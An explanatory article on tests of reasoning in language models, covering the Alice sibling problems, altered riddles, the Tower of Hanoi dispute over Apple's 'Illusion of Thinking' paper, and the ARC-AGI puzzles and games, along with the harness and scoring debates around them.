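Some small changes have had much larger effects. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each of her brothers has seven sisters, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that the leading models of the time often failed such problems, and called this a "complete reasoning breakdown". The final version of the paper, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), made a more measured claim and focused mainly on how much a model's accuracy depended on the particular numbers in the problem.

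They used four versions of the problem:

| Brothers | Sisters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The answer is always the number of sisters plus one, so no version needs harder arithmetic than another. Yet GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. Averaged over all four versions and several prompts, GPT-4o was right 59 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent. Most other models scored below 40 percent, and some never got the answer right.

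Luck cannot explain why GPT-4 almost always solved some versions and almost never solved others. The team asked it each version 60 times with each prompt, so the standard error is at most 6.5 points. But asking one question 60 times only gives a precise score for that question. The settings also made each model tend to repeat its most likely answer, which pushes scores towards 0 or 100 percent, although the team reports that other settings gave the same overall pattern. The results show that these models were unreliable on a very simple kind of problem, but four versions are too few to show how unreliable they were on sibling problems in general.

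The team checked whether the models lacked some basic skill that the problem requires. It kept the description of Alice's family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original problem did well on these questions, and most of the fluctuation disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because its answer, like that of the original problem, is the number of Alice's sisters plus one. The models could count Alice among the girls, but they often failed to work out how the number of sisters depends on whose sisters are being counted, and so left her out when counting her brother's sisters.

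The four versions differ in their order as well as their numbers. Two mention the sisters before the brothers and two do the reverse, so one can't be sure which difference caused the models' errors. Neither difference should affect someone who understands the problem. The problem is also ambiguous, strictly speaking, because Alice's brother might have half-sisters. To rule out this kind of ambiguity, Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about male and female friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The models' accuracy still fluctuated strongly.

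Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved the original problem nearly every time, and also a version with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a new version in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven, Bob and his six brothers). Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem, public since May 2024, was in the model's training data.

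To see whether contamination could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100 percent on most of the original versions, but it still did badly on the one with both Alice and Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. The timing makes it doubtful, since the Claude model came out only weeks after the problem became public, though similar puzzles may have been online for longer.

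### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on the problem about friends and on two harder problems, one about cousins and one about colleagues. Across the three problems, the largest ordinary models averaged below 20 percent, while most reasoning models with around 32 billion weights averaged between 30 and 60 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent with only small fluctuations, but the scores of most other reasoning models still fluctuated strongly.

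High scores on much harder mathematics did not guarantee success on the problem about friends. The table compares accuracy on that problem with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of advanced secondary-school problems.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

The last of these models seems not to have understood how the friends in the problem were related, even though it could solve difficult mathematics. But s1.1-32B, in the same table, did far better with the same number of weights, so it would be risky to generalise. The newest of the main models in the study, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the results don't show how often current models make this mistake.

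### Riddles without a trick

The changes to Alice's family do not affect the method needed to solve the problem, but changing one word in the riddle about the cowboy and his horse means that the solver needs a different method. Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by altering a few words, while keeping the structure and length. Their cowboy stays only one night, and his horse is called Sunday, so in the altered version he leaves on Monday. In another pair, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and there are four people.

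The team gave each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times, producing 5,400 answers. It also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit. The table shows the average scores and the scores of four of the models.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
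| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.0% | 86.0% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. About nine in ten of their wrong answers to these relied on a trick that wasn't there. When people got a real riddle wrong, they had usually made the opposite mistake and taken it literally.

Questions that look like riddles nearly always have a trick, so the models may have been playing the odds, as GPT-4 seemed to do with ciphers. Even so, the odds should stop mattering once the question itself settles the answer. "A grandfather, a father and a son" is a good answer when there are three fish, but with four fish, one each, it leaves a fish over. Fascendini and colleagues similarly reply that even if assuming a trick is statistically sensible, a model that does so out of habit hasn't checked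 whether the question needs one.

### Did the models remember the answers?

When the models had to complete the real riddles from memory, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of them almost word for word, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only 3 percent. Models that reproduced more of the riddles also tended to solve more of them.

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For a model that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance on each, the team estimates that remembering the riddle one standard deviation better goes with a rise to about 59 percent on the original and a fall to about 43 percent on the altered version. A general weakness with riddles would lower both scores, so this is good evidence that the models were often recalling an answer instead of working it out. It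 is still only a correlation, though, and the most famous riddles may also have the most tempting tricks.

Memorising a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3 percent of the altered ones, while Claude did so in more than three quarters. Anyone who explains the failure as a weakness of language models in general has to account for Gemini's success.

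The comparison with people is less even than it looks, because few participants knew the original riddles and the team excluded answers from those who said they did. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also blurt out "Sunday is his horse" on hearing the version with Monday. To separate the effect of knowing a riddle from the difference between people and models, a study would need to teach people the originals before giving them the altered versions.

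### The prompt and the scoring

Many of the altered riddles still end with a question like "How is that possible?", which suggests that something surprising needs explaining. The question is odd when a cowboy arrives on Sunday and leaves the next day, so a cooperative listener might look for a hidden meaning. But people saw the same wording and still got 80.5 percent of the altered riddles right, so the question does not force anyone to look for a trick.

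Fascendini and colleagues also departed from their scoring plan. They had preregistered a rule that accepted only one intended answer to each question, but then found that some questions had other valid answers, so they accepted those too. For example, the cowboy's horse could be called Sunday even if he leaves on Monday. Changing the scoring after seeing the answers can bias results toward a team's hypothesis, but this change worked against it, because the models' gap between real and altered riddles was larger under the original rule. Under that rule, people scored 36.7 percent on real riddles and 77.4 percent on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers, but this probably mattered little, since it agreed closely with a person who independently scored 240 of them.

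A more serious limitation is that the models had almost no chance to work through the riddles. None used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, where they could write out their working, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had hardly any trouble with clearly irrelevant clauses. The two tasks are too different to show that writing out the working explains the better results, but the comparison suggests that the riddle scores may not be the best these models can do.

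Repeating the riddles with extended reasoning turned on would test this. If the trick answers disappeared, the models' mistake would look like that of people who say Moses took two of each animal onto the Ark because they don't stop to check, even though they know it was Noah. If many trick answers remained, as many errors did when reasoning models tried the Alice problems, haste would no longer be a good explanation.

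## The Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over collapsing accuracy

The tests with riddles and word problems changed the details of short questions. In June 2025, researchers at Apple instead tested models on longer and longer versions of the same puzzle. They used the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

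A short recipe works for any number of disks. To move N disks to the third peg, move the top N − 1 to the second peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the other N − 1 on top of it. Moving N − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same recipe applies, and so on down to a single disk. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and twenty take more than a million. The solution gets longer very quickly, but someone who understands the puzzle with five disks has nothing new to learn with ten.

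### What the Apple researchers found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

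The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. With the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

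As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. But near the size at which they began to fail, the chains got shorter, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was clearest in o3-mini. The team also put a solution method in the prompt for two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a method.

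The paper attracted a lot of attention. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took it as proof that even the latest models fail to reason reliably beyond their training data. The blogger Zvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, did not dispute the experiments but objected to people presenting a failure to write out every step as an inability to reason.

### A rebuttal that began as a joke

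The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* at first reported it as a reply from Anthropic. Lawsen later wrote that he had "intended [it] as obvious satire", in a post quoted in Kellogg (2025), *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke and maintained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Apple's finding still stood.

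Lawsen's arguments can be judged on their merits, whatever he intended. He corrected some mistakes in a revised version, and one of his objections led the Apple team to change its paper. The team answered its critics in an appendix.

### Long answers and small errors

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of a flawless shortest solution is then

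p^(2ᴺ − 1)

The table shows this chance for a model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right. It also shows the length of the answer, using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

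This model would look excellent with five disks and hopeless with fifteen, although its grasp of the puzzle would be the same. Fifteen disks would also require more than the 64,000 tokens that Claude and the DeepSeek models could write. The Apple team accepted the point about the token limit and removed all sizes above twelve disks from the revised paper.

Running out of space can't explain failures at eight disks, though. In the first version of his reply, Lawsen estimated that the models would run out at about seven disks, but he had assumed that they wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. His corrected estimate was 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

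A fixed risk of error per move doesn't fit the results well either. Claude solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time, which suggests an error rate of about one move in a thousand. At that rate it should have solved eight disks about three times out of four, but its accuracy had already collapsed at that size. It also sometimes went wrong within 50 moves with twelve disks, even though it got through more than 100 with ten. Its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew.

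Errors might still build up in a less simple way. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and varying how many of the first moves the model had to list. The prompt gave a rule for which disk to move: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer, and the shape of the drop matched a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The match doesn't prove that this is the cause, but the experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when the puzzle stays the same size and the model is given the method.

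The Apple team had considered a narrower version of this objection, that the mistakes come from the randomness with which software usually picks each token. A long answer gives the software many chances to pick a bad one. The team set DeepSeek-R1's "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The model then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random picks it had solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. So random picks did not cause the collapse. But a network's most probable token can also be wrong, and over hundreds of moves such mistakes add up just as random ones do, so the experiment doesn't answer the broader objection.

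### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also objected to the form the answer had to take. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a small number of trials.

A program for 15 disks is no harder to write than one for eight or three, because only one number changes. The result shows that the models knew the method well enough to write it as working code. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence that a model can reason through the steps. They compared their test to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the integral and wants to see whether the student can work it out without software.

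They are right that a model could have memorised the program. But if the models had already memorised it, then the models knew how to solve the puzzle and still failed to list the moves, which limits what their own experiment can show.

Lawsen suggested that the models could have listed all the moves but stopped early to save space. When someone else repeated the test, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Stopping early may explain some failures, but it would produce a list that is too short, not an illegal move after 40 legal ones. It could also help explain why the chains of thought shrank, if the models had begun to sketch the pattern instead of working through it.

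*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using only puzzles whose solutions fit comfortably into the answer. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, the limit is eight disks. The study also compares models with and without tools such as code execution. Across all 44 kinds of task, GPT-5's accuracy was about 17 percent lower without tools, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano was 44 percent lower. A score without tools can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will do with them.

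The software engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether such puzzles are a good test of reasoning. Developers trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, so the models may have better methods for those than for toy puzzles. Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, quotes Goedecke's complaint that the puzzles "require computer-like algorithm-following" more than the kind of reasoning mathematics needs. That description fits the Tower of Hanoi once the solver knows the procedure, but River Crossing requires the solver to find a plan.

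### River crossings that nobody could make

Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With N pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds k people, everyone can get across only if

k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

The team had used a boat for two in puzzles with up to three pairs, and a boat for three in larger ones. A boat for three can't get six or more pairs across, so the models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. The revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It correctly explains that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which alters the structure of the problem, but this understates the original mistake.

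The Apple team's best reply to the objection about length was that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. A model that gets 99.9 percent of crossings right would complete all 11 without a mistake about 99 percent of the time. Claude typically made its first illegal move at about the fourth crossing.

Lawsen argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi the recipe determines every move, but in River Crossing the solver has to choose between several possible crossings and foresee where each will lead. This explains how a model can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail after four in River Crossing. But on this account the models still failed to find a short plan. The six people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, and a model with 64,000 tokens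 had room to list them all. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of River Crossing, in which case the failure would resemble GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, the version that takes 11 crossings, so failing at that size was a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

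It also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is fairly easy because one pair can act as the crew and take the others over one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no crossing can break the rules. The solution still takes 197 crossings, and a model that writes that many correct moves in a row does not fail because of length alone. The Tower of Hanoi is different because the solver has to keep track of where all the disks are.

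### One move at a time

If the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with three to ten disks, running each size ten times and starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

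In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a much smaller model to solve a puzzle with 20 disks. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, does not use extended reasoning, and they asked it for one move per request. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and the software put both into the next prompt. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

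The software around a model in a test is called its harness, and here it did much of the work. It asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model tended to write at length when it was confused. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

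1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

With p = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9 percent, compared with practically zero without voting. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. When the team ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times, but in the full puzzle one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

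Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy because they wanted to test whether it could carry out instructions, not whether it could discover a solution. Their result shows that errors need not accumulate over a long task if something catches them, though it doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could have solved the puzzle alone.

### Knowing the recipe, carrying it out and choosing to

To pass Apple's test, a model had to know how to solve the puzzle, carry out the solution without error, and write out every move instead of stopping early or abbreviating. A wrong list of moves doesn't show which of these the model failed to do.

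The models probably didn't fail the Tower of Hanoi for lack of knowledge. They could write a program to solve it, and giving them the recipe didn't help, though it should have if they hadn't known it. The case is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the prompt gave only a general search method, which was to try each possible move and go back if it led nowhere. The models still had to find the solution themselves, so their failure can't show that they were unable to follow one they had been given.

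With the Tower of Hanoi, the Apple experiment mainly measured whether a model could carry out a known method in one go, without tools, and to some extent whether it kept trying. The difficulty seems to have been keeping track of the position. When Meyerson and colleagues gave models the current position and asked for a single move, the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. Of the commercial models they compared, o3-mini made the fewest errors, although it had collapsed in Apple's test. It could work out what a single move does but couldn't reliably produce hundreds of moves in a row. *LEAD* (2026) asks for the position after every move, to distinguish choosing the wrong move from recording its result wrongly.

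This makes the collapse fairly weak evidence that the models didn't understand the Tower of Hanoi. A person who loses their place after 200 moves may still fully understand the puzzle, and people usually have the disks in front of them, whereas the models had to track the disks through their own text. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people under the same conditions, so nobody knows how many would get through 255 moves without a board. The failures on River Crossing are stronger evidence, because there the models could not find a plan only 11 moves long.

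### How far the limit has moved

Apple's study tested only models from early 2025 or before. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, and again attributed failures on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound as the solution gets longer. In July 2026 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called Apple's results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He blamed a quirk in the training of older models and said that the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onwards.

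If the quirk was that models gave up too early, better training could well have removed it. Accumulating errors are harder to eliminate, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. To have an even chance of listing every move correctly, a model can make no more than about one error per 1,500 moves with ten disks, and one per 47,000 with 15. Bubeck didn't say how many disks the newer models can manage, so we can't tell from his statement whether the limit has disappeared in practice or only moved to larger puzzles.

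The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", the limit of the steps they have learned to follow, and that newer models have pushed it further, though unevenly. He suspects that they mostly do this by learning from more examples, not by learning the algorithm. The programs that Lawsen collected show that models can at least state the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but they don't necessarily use it when they write out the moves.

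Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not that counts as reasoning. Someone who asks a model to check a thousand invoices against a fixed rule has the same concern, because a mistake does the same damage whether the model misunderstood the rule or lost its place. The remedy may differ, however, because voting can correct occasional slips, as it did in the million-move puzzle, but not a misunderstanding that most of the votes share.

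## Grid puzzles and unfamiliar games: the ARC tests

The Tower of Hanoi is so well known that a model may only have to carry out a method it learned in training. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test with no such method to learn. In 2019 he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how skilled it already is. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat any human, but its strength doesn't show how quickly it could learn a different game. Measuring intelligence in this sense means giving a system an unfamiliar task and seeing how much experience it needs before it does well.

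### Working out a rule from a few examples

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.) Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. The puzzles need no language or knowledge of history or science. They rely on abilities that children have by about four, such as counting a few things and seeing that some cells belong together as an object.

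Here is one pair from a simple puzzle that Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) discuss in *PotARCin*. People see the grids in colour, but language models usually receive them as digits, with 0 for black, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 5 for grey.

| First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|
| 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 |
| 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 |
| 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 |

Each row of the first grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of that row in the second grid. A grey cell on the left makes the row red, one in the middle makes it yellow, and one on the right makes it green. If the new grid has its grey cells on the right in the top row, on the left in the second and in the middle in the third, the rows of the answer are green, red and yellow, from top to bottom.

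### How models caught up

The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ordinary language models did badly even as they grew much larger. Reasoning models did much better. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent at its high-effort setting, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

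ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test has the same format as the first but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of half a minute. The winner of that year's competition solved 24 percent. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 98.5 percent on the first test and 95.8 percent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

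The organisers had begun to doubt what such scores meant. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues concluded that reasoning models work reliably only where their training data covers the subject well and a program can check the answers. They wrote that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. One piece of evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote in its reasoning about a puzzle that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is the correct ARC colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, so the format must have been in the model's training data.

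The puzzles used for scoring are private, so the model couldn't have memorised their answers. But a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a private puzzle would still be new to the model but would closely resemble many it had practised on. The organisers believed that something like this had happened, though they couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it had helped.

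Beger and colleagues checked for overfitting by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, such as a question mark for 1. Over two runs, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79 to 65 percent on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Since the rules hadn't changed, some of its success must have depended on the digits. That may be because it had trained on ARC puzzles, or because models handle rows of digits better than rows of punctuation. But it kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1, the easier test.

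### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but must work out what these actions do and how to win. A model's prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

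Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, to make sure that luck would hardly ever get a player past the first level.

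Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it writes that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, not that a typical person can. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for the competition. The public games are easier than the private ones and share few mechanics with them.

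### Scoring actions against people's

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because Chollet's definition is about how much experience learning takes. Let *a* be the number of actions that a model took to complete a level, and *h* the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed it. The score for the level is

S = (the smaller of 1.15 and h / a)²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A model scores 100 percent if it takes 10 actions, but only 25 percent if it takes 20. ARC Prize stops the attempt at 50 actions. Squaring the ratio means a model gains little by trying everything until something works. The limit of 1.15 means finding a trick on one level can't make up for failing several others.

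Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. A model that completes the first three levels with as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those levels, it scores 10 percent. A low score can mean that a model completed few levels, or that it completed many but used far more actions than people do.

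### From under 1 percent to 100

When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The table shows how scores on the private games rose over the year under two harnesses. The November scores come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | |
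| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness made a difference of 37 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, and it changes which of the November models comes first.

### What a harness lets a model remember

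The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

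OpenAI then let Sol keep its reasoning and had the software summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table, which come from harder, private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 percent with Opus 5's official 30.2 percent, but the two models had played different games.

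ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness. It wanted to compare models under equal conditions and to measure the models rather than the skill of people who build software around them. In one of its tests, a harness designed with a few of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet replied to OpenAI that harnesses made for the test, or containing knowledge of it, are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the costs.

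Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores with both the standard harness and the adapter. In the standard harness, a model has to choose what to write down for later turns. The adapter uses the provider's method for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness, but were at least 96.7 percent with the adapter at every level, including "none".

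The score with the adapter is the better measure of whether Astra understood the games. Under the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after every move, while people who play these games remember their thoughts. This loss can make a model fail at a game it has understood, which is the kind of obstacle Millière and Rathkopf warn about. The standard score is more relevant to whether a model is truly general. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should cope with the standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill.

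### How Astra played

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The best models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize's staff had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person.

Astra kept notes on the games in a compact code that it invented as it played. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for the order in which to adjust two mechanisms, drawn in colours 8 and 10. In another, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models, meaning descriptions of a game's objects and rules that a player can use to predict what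 an action will do.

A model can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. These notes are harder to dismiss, because in the standard harness they are how a model passes its conclusions on to later turns. If they misdescribed the rules, the later moves should suffer. (Whether networks also contain such models internally is a separate question.)

In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to the ability Grimm requires for understanding. But the programs did some of the calculations for Astra, and the people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools.

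The comparison with people also favors Astra because thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason at length before each move. People had about 20 minutes for a game and earned five dollars for each one they finished, which gave them a reason to play fast but not to save moves. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 in basic pay for each game a person attempted.

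### The competition systems

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition for systems that work offline, which rules out the large commercial models. The organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24 percent, and three other teams also passed 85 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent. According to ARC Prize, the lab's mid-year entry was a small language model that treated each game as a programming problem.

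*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another of the leading systems, in which an openly available language model tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions. The model saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public ranking for ARC-AGI-3, without training its network on the test games.

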